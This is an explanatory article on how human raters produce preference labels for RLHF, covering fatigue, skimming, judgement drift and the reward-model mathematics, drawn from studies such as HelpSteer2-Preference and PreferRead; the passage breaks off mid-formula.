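# Annotator fatigue, shortcuts and after-the-fact reasons in human preference labelling

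## What is a preference label, and what is a rater asked to do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. A rater ("annotator" in many papers) reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better answer. The preference label is a record of that choice, sometimes with a note of how strong the preference was. In the standard recipe, developers first train the language model on examples of good answers. They then use thousands of preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, traces this recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022.

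The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most requests, but people can still compare answers. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that a core reason for the method's success is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both can be wrong.

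### One comparison, from the rater's side

Companies rarely publish how they collect labels. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the largest recent public datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) documents one of these datasets in unusual detail, so this section uses that dataset as its example. It is one dataset from one vendor, and large labs may collect labels differently.

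Scale AI, a data-labelling company, sent each item to between three and five raters, who worked independently. A rater first scored each of the two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which made ten scores per item. The rater then chose one of seven preference options. Three were for Response 1 being much better, better or slightly better (recorded as −3, −2 and −1), and three were for Response 2 being slightly better, better or much better (1, 2 and 3). The last option, that neither response was valid, was for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Finally, the rater wrote a reason in a free-text box, with very little instruction on how to write it.

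Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. The forced choice seems to capture something that the scores miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

The guidelines rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and raters should favour the higher-ranked criterion when two conflict. Raters should search the internet when they are unsure of a fact. They should prefer an answer that challenges a false premise in the question, and one that admits uncertainty when the question has no definite answer. They should penalise padding under clarity. They should use "slightly better" only for pairs that do not differ in instruction following or correctness. If everything else is equal, they should prefer the shorter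 answer.

Each item takes a fair amount of work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor dataset, gives average lengths for both datasets. These add up to about 3,700 characters of conversation and answers to read per HelpSteer2-Preference item and about 6,000 per HelpSteer3-Preference item, not counting any fact-checking.

In one worked example in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, the prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis, the effect of light intensity on it, and the ways plants have adapted. Response 1 has numbered stages and bullet points and is about twice as long as Response 2, which is three plain paragraphs. The guidelines rate Response 1 slightly better because, although both are correct, its style and formatting are preferable and it adds some facts. This is consistent with the rules, which favour the shorter answer only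 when nothing else separates the two. But a rater who learned the job from this example could reasonably conclude that, between two correct answers, the longer and more structured one should be preferred.

The procedure then combines several raters' choices into one label. Suppose four raters gave the photosynthesis pair −1, −1, −2 and 1. The procedure keeps the three closest choices, here −1, −1 and −2, and rounds their mean, which gives −1. If the three closest choices span more than two points, it discards the item, which happened to 10% of items. It also excludes items from training if their average rounds to zero, which removed another 22%. After this filtering, which considerably raises measured agreement between raters, 7,118 pairs remained.

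### From labels to scores

The reward model is itself a language model, with an extra output layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, $r$. Labels are choices and contain no such numbers, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, gives it in this form, for answers $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt:

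$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Turned round, this gives the score gap that corresponds to any rate of choice:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If raters choose $A$ 70% of the time, the gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% rate gives about 2.2. The rate depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and a score alone does not show whether an answer is good.

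In training, the penalty for each pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rater's choice. If the two answers have equal scores, the penalty is 0.69. If the scores differ by 0.85, the penalty falls to 0.36 when the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and rises to 1.20 when the rater chose the other. If 70 out of 100 labels favour one kind of answer, the total penalty is smallest at a gap of 0.85, because a wider gap adds more penalty on the other 30 labels than it removes on the 70. The reward model therefore learns how often raters choose one kind of answer over another, and training treats that frequency as quality.

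Lambert notes that most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Wang and colleagues got better results for HelpSteer2-Preference by multiplying the penalty by the strength, so that a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better".

The formula does not include the rater's reasons. The gap is 0.85 whether 70% of raters choose an answer because it is more accurate or because it is longer. The formula also assumes a stable preference to estimate. Lambert argues that RLHF mostly fails to meet the conditions for representing someone's preferences with a single score, since preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and have many dimensions. His argument is a lecturer's summary of theory and psychology, and he does not measure how large any of these effects is in preference labelling.

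### From scores to a trained model

The last step needs no rater. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. For each training prompt, the model generated four answers and the reward model scored them. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, compared each score with the average of the other three, then made the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its starting point.

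The trained model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test of general helpfulness, against 55.7 for the original. Its answers on another test grew from about 1,730 to about 2,200 characters. Wang and colleagues think the extra text is meaningful, because the model improved on a third test that corrects for length. However, GPT-4-Turbo was the judge in all three tests, so the gains are in ratings given by another AI model.

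Here a reward model trained on 6,766 pairs scored every answer that the language model generated during training. A habit that raters share can therefore affect scores on prompts that no rater saw. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), but the language model still learns from the same labels.

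### Where human labels are still used in 2026

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. The RLHF Book lists it beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. Such rewards require tasks with a clear correct answer, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes. A story or a piece of personal advice has none, so developers use human preference labels, AI judges or rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or a model marks an answer against. AI judges have stood in for human feedback for some years, as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts. How the leading labs mix human and AI labels is not public, according to Lambert.

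Preference labels can influence new models long after the raters have finished, because developers reuse both labelled datasets and existing reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, includes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, including some from the human-labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 sets. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a model whose developers collected no new labels and used an existing open reward model.

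Labs also still buy new human judgements. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, who could search the web but could not use language models. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that tens of thousands of experts grade answers against rubrics through Mercor, a company that supplies them to AI labs. The rate in the title of PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) is for a civil rights attorney. These reports are good evidence that labs still buy human judgement but weaker evidence about preference labels, because grading against a rubric is a different task from choosing between two answers. Pairwise comparison has its own market. By Lambert's account, Arena, a company that grew out of a public site where users vote between anonymous models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in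 2026.

### Four separate claims about raters

People who doubt preference labels often treat four claims as one complaint when they say that raters are tired, lazy, easily impressed and unaware of their own reasons. Each claim can be true while the other three are false. The cases below are invented and show only that the claims are logically separate.

| Claim | A case in which only this claim holds |
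|---|---|
| Raters tire (fatigue) | A rater reads every answer in full all day. By the fifth hour she misses factual errors that she would have caught in the first. Her mistakes favour no particular style, and her reasons are honest. |
| Raters economise on effort (satisficing) | A rater reads only the opening paragraph of each answer, from his first item of the morning. He judges the substance of what he has read, and writes that he went by the openings. |
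| Raters respond to surface features | A rested rater reads and checks everything, sees that the plainer answer is more accurate, chooses the neatly formatted one anyway, and writes that the layout decided it. |
| Raters misreport their reasons (confabulation) | A rested, careful rater prefers an answer because its argument agrees with her politics. She sincerely writes that it was more complete. |

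Fatigue, shortcuts and after-the-fact reasons are hard to separate in practice because one can lead to another. A tired rater may start to skim, a skimming rater has little to judge by except length and layout, and a rater who skimmed is unlikely to admit it in a written explanation that their employer reads. Each of these links needs its own evidence. Skimming also has causes other than tiredness. *Humans in the machine*, a bianet feature on contract AI trainers, describes a worker whose client cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that took longer. This is one anonymous account, but such pressure to hurry applies to a fresh rater as much as to a tired one.

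HelpSteer2-Preference raters had instructions to reward good formatting, but to give more weight to instruction following and correctness. Preferring the tidier answer is therefore an error only when that answer is worse on one of those two criteria, and a critic who calls the preference a bias has to show that it was.

It also matters which claim is true because guessing and shortcuts affect the reward model differently. Take a pair in which careful raters would choose the better answer 70% of the time, for a gap of 0.85. If 40% of the labels come from raters who are so tired that they guess, the rate falls to 62% and the gap to 0.49, but the better answer still wins more often. If the same 40% instead come from raters who always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is the worse one, the better answer wins only 42% of the time. The gap becomes −0.32, and the reward model learns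 the wrong order. Adding more raters of the same kind would average out the guessing but not the preference for length, which is a shared bias, an error that many people make in the same direction.

The labels alone seldom show which of these has happened. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of items and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit these figures. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the raters did their job, or raters may lean towards whatever they read last, which would be a shortcut.

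## Do raters' judgements drift over a session or a campaign?

Lambert's claim that preferences drift during labelling is hard to test because labels can change over time for reasons other than tiredness. A rater whose afternoon labels differ from her morning labels may have learned the task, been given harder pairs or received new instructions. Most of the measurements also come from other kinds of work, such as labelling tweets or photographs, so they apply to preference labels only by analogy.

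### Why a change in labels need not be fatigue

Suppose a rater chooses the longer answer in 55% of pairs before lunch and 65% after. At least five causes could produce that change, and each on its own would leave a different pattern in the ratings.

| Cause | When the labels change | Effect of a night's rest | If she unknowingly judges an old pair again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Gradually, with time since the last break | Reverses the change | Her answer may change, usually for the worse |
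| Practice | Quickly at first, then more slowly | None | Her answer may change, usually for the better |
| A shift in her standards | At any time | None | Her answer may change, mostly in one direction |
| Different pairs | When the supply of pairs changes | None | Her answer stays the same |
| New guidelines | On a known date, for every rater | None | Her answer may change if the date falls between the two judgements |

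These causes can also cancel out. A rater who learns as fast as she tires will have a flat accuracy curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, study how an AI system should decide when to hand a case to a human expert, and they simulate experts who change over time. For practice they use a standard formula, in which accuracy at step $t$ is

$$p_t = p_\infty - (p_\infty - p_1)\,t^{-c}$$

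With Mou and colleagues' settings, accuracy starts at 65%, reaches 80% at the second step and 94% at the tenth, and then slowly approaches 100%. In another of their curves, accuracy rises from 85% to 99% and then falls to 60%. Comparing only the start and end of that curve would show a 25-point drop but miss the expert's 39-point drop from her peak. Mou and colleagues chose these numbers and did not fit them to any real person.

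A rater's standards can also shift because of what she has been reading. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites Levari and colleagues (2018), who found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. Warnings and incentives did not stop them. The same could plausibly happen in preference labelling. If a new model makes fewer factual errors, raters may begin to count smaller slips as errors, and their labels would change even if nobody was tired.

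Randomly shuffling all the pairs before work begins makes the morning and afternoon pairs alike on average, so any difference between their labels beyond chance must come from the rater or her instructions. Shuffling also keeps drift from distorting comparisons between kinds of item, because drift then raises or lowers the labels for all of them together.

Hidden repeats are pairs that the rater judges twice without being told. The pair doesn't change, so a different answer must come from the rater or her instructions. But people contradict themselves at random, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If a rater changes her answer on 16 of 80 repeated pairs through inconsistency alone, about eight changes will go each way. A split of 13 to 3 or worse would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so it would be decent evidence of drift. That split is a net shift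 of 10 pairs in 80, or 12.5 percentage points, so 80 repeats can reveal only fairly large drift in a rater this inconsistent.

Neither safeguard separates the effects of fatigue from those of practice. To do that, a researcher needs either correct answers to compare the labels with or a record of breaks, because rest should undo the effects of fatigue but not those of practice.

### Ten weeks of labelling tweets

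*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep decline. Three undergraduates labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and then worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. The software recorded the time of every label.

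The three students agreed less and less. Randolph's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by choosing labels at random, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and about 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as excellent by convention but does not show the decline.

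The students also began to repeat labels more often. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The growth was consistent for two students and weaker for the third. From the fifth batch on, the same two also produced more runs of five or more identical labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were on autopilot and had stopped thinking about each tweet.

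Longer runs can have a more innocent explanation. If a rater judges every tweet on its merits and the tweets arrive in random order, the average run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tweets that receive label $i$. The final dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an expected run of about 1.6. A batch that was 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would give 1.85, with no autopilot at all. A different mix of tweets, or a student who had gradually come to call more tweets neutral, could therefore lengthen the runs as much as carelessness would.

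The students also got faster, which looks like the effect of practice rather than simple carelessness, at least in the early batches. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in the practice batch to under nine seconds by the sixth. The biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

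What predicted agreement best was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy and read borderline tweets the same way. They also note that the gaps between students' labelling times grew during the campaign, from less than a day on average in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, as coursework and end-of-semester preparation delayed the work. It is therefore hard to tell whether the gaps lowered agreement or both changed as the campaign went on.

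It is also odd that kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, and then does not drop again until the gap exceeds a day. Fatigue and shifting standards should lower agreement more gradually. One possible explanation is that students working side by side talked about the tweets. The software hid their labels from each other, but the timestamps cannot show whether they spoke.

Harder tweets seem an unlikely cause, though Abdulmumin and colleagues could check only rough signs of difficulty. Agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently a program identified its language as Setswana. Neither check would detect, for example, more irony in the later batches. Irony matters because most disagreements were between negative and neutral, and Setswana political commentary often falls between the two.

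The decline in agreement is large and real, but the evidence that fatigue caused it is weak. Each student labelled each tweet only once, so the data do not show whether a student's view of a tweet changed. Agreement is also an incomplete measure of drift, because it falls when raters drift apart but could have stayed high if all three had drifted in the same direction.

### Two annotators with hidden repeats

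Zamaraeva and colleagues studied whether readers of research papers find the phrase "rather than" annoying, now that language models use it so often. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches on different days. They did not know which paper each use came from, and each saw the items in a different random order. In each batch, 40 items from early in the order reappeared later under new identifiers, so each annotator labelled 80 hidden repeats.

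| | Annotator A1 | Annotator A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats that kept their label | 61 of 80 (76%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Repeats that changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats that changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| "Annoying" labels in successive fifths of the work | 6%, 11%, 10%, 12%, 8% | 5%, 6%, 8%, 6%, 9% |
| "Annoying" labels for 2026 papers, first and second batch | 11.5%, 11.6% | 5.6%, 10.0% |

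A1's rate of "annoying" labels rose after the first fifth of the work and then stayed roughly level. A2's rate was flat within each batch, but for the 2026 papers it nearly doubled from the first batch to the second. If time on task had caused this, the rate should have climbed within each batch. The mix of items doesn't explain the change well either. The second batch had a larger share of uses from 2026 papers, which annoyed the annotators far more often than older ones, and the effect Levari and colleagues described should have made A2 less ready to call any one use annoying. Something seems to have differed between the two days, but the data do not show what.

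The hidden repeats cannot show whether judgements changed between days, because each one compares an early and a late judgement within the same batch. The annotators would have had to see some items from the first batch again in the second. The repeats are also only a rough test of drift within a batch. A1 moved seven items into or out of "annoying", and a standard test would have detected drift only if all seven had moved the same way.

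A1 felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on. The overall rate does not support this, but the rates for some publication years hint at it. A1 found none of the 143 uses from 2019 papers annoying in the first batch and 4 of 100 in the second. In a later set of new items, A1's rate for 2026 papers was 17.9%, up from 11.5% across the two earlier batches, while A2's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The items were different, so this is weak evidence of drift, but it suggests that two people can change in opposite directions over the same campaign.

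Of the studies with measurements here, this one has the best design for detecting drift, and it found little within a session. But it studied only two people, both authors who expected the recent papers to annoy them more. Judging whether a phrase is irritating is also more personal than judging whether an answer follows instructions.

### How common is a sharp decline within a session?

CIFAR-10H, a much larger dataset, gives some idea. This public dataset records how 2,571 crowd workers sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, truck and ship. Each worker labelled 200 photographs in one sequence, with ten attention checks mixed in. The correct categories are known, so accuracy is easy to measure. It averaged 94.9%.

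Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 photographs with their accuracy on the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for only 18 workers, or 0.7%. Half of those 18 passed the attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs don't explain the drop.

The 18 did not all decline in the same way. Mou and colleagues picked out three of them because their curves showed distinct forms of drift:

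- One was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got sharply worse. This worker passed only six of the ten attention checks.
- Another fell to about 15% accuracy between the 100th and 120th photographs and then recovered fully. That looks more like a distraction than fatigue, which should not disappear while the work continues.
- The third improved at the start, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered.

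The collapse after 120 photographs comes from one worker out of 2,571, chosen as an example of extreme drift, so it is not evidence of a typical limit on human attention.

Some of the 18 may not have drifted. If a worker's underlying accuracy stays at 95%, the difference between their scores on two sets of 100 photographs has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a fall of more than 10 would be very unlikely. At 80%, the standard deviation is nearly 6 points, and about one such worker in 30 would show a fall that large by chance. Chance produces gains as well as losses, so a fair count of drifters would need to subtract the number of workers who gained more than 10 points.

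CIFAR-10H is therefore good evidence that sharp declines are rare in a short session of easy work. It is weaker evidence about small declines. If every worker had lost two points, hardly anyone would have crossed the 10-point line, but the labels would still have got worse. The work is also very different from preference labelling, because a worker can recognise a truck at a glance, while a preference rater has to read a conversation and two answers. Longer reading could tire people sooner, though the greater variety might keep them interested.

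Radiology is closer to preference labelling in difficulty, and Mou and colleagues cite two studies of it. In a workshop study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This is a big difference, but we cannot tell from these two figures alone whether the same people read comparable cases at both times.

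Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the versions that senior doctors approved. The drafts and approved versions grew less alike over the working day, with a partial recovery around lunchtime that weakened towards the end of the week. If fatigue were the cause, we would expect a recovery after a break. But Mou and colleagues point out that similarity between drafts is not the same as accuracy, and more complicated cases or a more exacting senior doctor could also lead to more rewriting in the afternoon.

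Mou and colleagues used this pattern to simulate a radiologist whose accuracy varies between 50% and 100% during the week. They enlarged the swings to test their method and caution against reading them as an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

### Time on task in preference labelling

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, claims to have measured fatigue in people comparing model answers. Du recruited 15 professional annotators and split them at random into three groups of five. One group chose the better answer, another used a five-point scale, and the third used Du's own method, with one slider for how much they supported an answer and another for how much they opposed it. Whatever was left over counted as hesitation. All three groups labelled the same 1,000 examples from each of three datasets.

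| | Simple choice | Five-point scale | Du's sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality per hour | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Seconds per example | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| Reported difficulty, from 1 to 10 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

The top row would give the most relevant number on fatigue in preference labelling if it were reliable, but Du does not define "quality" in that row and reports the results without error bars or a statistical test. If quality is a proportion between 0 and 1, the simple-choice figure is hard to believe, because an annotator who started the day at 0.90 would fall to 0.58 after four hours, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

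Another reason for caution is that each group had five people, so one annotator with unusual stamina could account for much of the difference. The group that reported the most difficulty did not lose the most quality, which is a little surprising if mental effort drives the decline. Du also designed the method that performed best. The experiment is a reason to measure fatigue properly, but its hourly rates are too uncertain to use for planning shifts or correcting labels.

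### The rater-state hypothesis

Raters who guess when tired do less harm to a reward model than drift that pushes many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose one such drift, in which raters who work under lasting psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. A model trained on their labels would then learn to answer people in distress that way.

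Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways in which distressing material could put strain on preference raters. Some raters may also do safety labelling, where they read violent or abusive material, and carry the strain over into preference work. Others may meet distressing material in preference work itself, when the prompts concern self-harm, abuse or a crisis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of either in preference raters. The documented cases of strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unknown how often the people who do that work also do preference labelling.

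Their mathematics shows how such a shift would survive averaging. Let $p_0$ be the rate at which raters would choose the comforting answer in the absence of strain, $f$ the share of labels that raters give under strain, and $\delta$ the change in the rate that strain causes. The rate in the combined data is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

For example, if strain affects 20% of labels, and raters choose one answer 15 percentage points more often in those labels, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores goes from zero to 0.12. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 53% more precise.

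That gap is small, but later training can enlarge its effect. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The odds would rise by a factor of about 3.3 at a $\lambda$ of 0.1, but by only about 13% at a $\lambda$ of 1.

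Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each rater gives one label, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. By a standard formula from survey research, $1+(n-1)\rho$, their labels carry as much information as labels from about 48 independent raters. The correlation would not make the average shift larger. These inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

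Of their five predictions, the most relevant to drift is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow as the rater sees more distressing content. Testing this requires records that only companies and their labelling contractors hold, and the test would have to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks.

The other four predictions concern the trained models:

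- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different raters under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models should spend more of their answer on validation before they redirect the person.
- On borderline prompts about suicidal thoughts, affected models should offer support more often and give fewer stock refusals.

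Researchers can check at least some of these on public models, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk outline a pilot study to do so. But a positive result would not show that strained raters were the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list other possible explanations, including that a company deliberately trained its model to be warm towards people in distress. Researchers would need data on the raters to tell whether strain or deliberate training was the cause.

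They also say the hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes, or if individual raters showed no change within a session. These tests would be useful for any kind of drift, but most of the data they need are missing. Preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater identifier. They usually don't include time on task, breaks, workload or what the rater had seen before. Without such records, the size of the shift, $f\delta$, is unknown and could be zero.

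## How carefully do raters read, and would they give the same answer twice?

Raters can read badly even when they are not tired or under strain, because reading two long answers properly takes effort and some people will put in less than the task needs. Krosnick (1991) described this problem in surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*. He proposed that when the best answer to a question would take substantial mental effort, some people give one that is merely satisfactory, which he called satisficing. In its milder form, people consider only part of what is relevant or weigh it in a biased way, and in its extreme form they answer without considering anything.

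Krosnick linked satisficing to habits such as choosing the first option that seems reasonable and giving similar ratings to very different things. A preference rater could do either, by picking Response 1 because it looks acceptable or by marking "slightly better" on pair after pair. But Krosnick was writing about attitude surveys, so we cannot infer from his theory how common these habits are in preference labelling.

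### A simple model of effort

A small model shows what satisficing could do to labels. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the logic. Suppose one answer is better but its rival looks better at a glance, and let $P$ be the probability that a rater chooses the better answer. The log-odds of that choice are

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 2e - 1$$

where $e$ is the rater's effort, from 0 to 1. The 2 is the better answer's advantage in quality, and the 1 is the rival's surface appeal. Effort multiplies only the quality term, because a rater has to read an answer to find out how good it is but can see its length and layout immediately.

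| Effort | Log-odds | Chooses the better answer | Would make the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 38% | 53% |
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 61% |

Surface features influence raters equally in every row. Raters' choices get worse only because they notice less of the quality that would outweigh those features. Below half effort, raters share a bias toward the worse answer and choose it more often than the better one.

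This could mislead someone who measures bias by counting how often raters choose the better-looking answer. Suppose that in half of all pairs the better answer also looks better, and the log-odds of choosing it are $2e+1$. Across all pairs, raters then choose the better-looking answer 61% of the time at full effort and 72% of the time at quarter effort. They would seem to care more about appearance, when they had only read less carefully.

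In the last column, the rater is assumed to judge the same pair twice, independently and with the same effort. A rater who ignores quality repeats her choice exactly as often as one who reads everything, because she follows surface features as reliably as the other follows quality. Consistent labels are therefore not evidence of careful reading, and consistency and care need separate tests.

### What raters read before they choose

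*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked what raters read by blurring the text. Raters had to move the mouse over the prompt and the two answers to reveal the words, and the software recorded where the cursor went. A word counted as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from a public collection of model answers that dates from 2022. The 300 participants were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

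Raters covered 59% of the words in the prompts and 55% of the words in the answers. Some skipping is normal, since readers spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the". But raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer and skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more words in the answer they went on to reject (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6).

These averages are hard to reconcile with the coverage figure. The answers were about 136 words long, so 55% coverage would leave about 61 words unread. De Langis and colleagues do not explain how they counted skipped words, so the difference between chosen and rejected answers is more useful than either average.

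They attribute the difference to raters often recognising the weaker answer early and not reading the rest of it. That would be a sensible way to save time if an answer opens with an obvious mistake. But a rater might also lose interest after a dull opening and reject an answer because they never reached its best paragraph. We cannot determine from the cursor records whether raters decided before or after they skipped text.

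Raters went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting, but raters may also have been swayed by whatever they read last. Overall, raters did not favour the answer in either position on the screen, so at least these raters were not simply taking the first acceptable answer.

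A rater can read a sentence carefully and still make a choice that most people would not understand. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other claimed that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. One rater spent a long time on the words about the weapon and chose the mayonnaise answer.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of labels. Raters who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had covered 57%, a difference that could easily be chance.

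That conclusion is fair, but it does not show that skimming is harmless. If an answer's only serious error is in its last paragraph and all three raters skip that paragraph, they may agree and still be wrong. Agreement was also fairly low overall, with two raters choosing the same answer about six times in ten.

Differences in difficulty could also hide a benefit of careful reading, because hard pairs need more reading than easy ones and still produce more disagreement. Raters who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and went back and forth between the two answers more often. This is probably because the pairs were difficult, not because reading slowly caused the disagreement.

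PreferRead is good evidence that raters skip the ends of answers, but it covers only short sessions with fairly short texts. Each participant read about 300 to 350 words per pair, while a HelpSteer3-Preference item, at about 6,000 characters, is roughly 1,000 words long. De Langis and colleagues also removed the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than a tenth of the words, so the results leave out the most extreme satisficing. The blurring may also have changed how people read. In a pilot study, some participants said the small window of clear text helped them concentrate, and others complained that it slowed them down.

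### Pay and time limits

How much a rater reads probably also depends on how they are paid. De Langis and colleagues recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 95%, so they had little reason to expect cheating, but they paid a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which rewarded speed. Someone who finished in 20 minutes earned $9 an hour, while someone who rushed through in ten minutes earned $18 an hour.

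Time limits could have a larger effect in commercial work. At the PreferRead raters' pace of about a third of a second per word, 1,000 words take more than five minutes to read, before any fact-checking. If a client allowed three minutes for such an item, raters would have to skim it. The AI trainer in the bianet feature faced this kind of pressure, but that account does not show how common such limits are in preference labelling. De Langis and colleagues varied neither pay nor time, so neither source measures how much less raters read under a tight limit.

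### The same pair, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people repeat their choices. The researchers paid participants $14 an hour to compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

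| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Equivalent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 71 to 29 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 85 to 15 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 80 to 20 |

A 59% rate looks close to a coin toss, but the last column shows why it may still carry information. If a rater chooses one answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of making the same choice twice is

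$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

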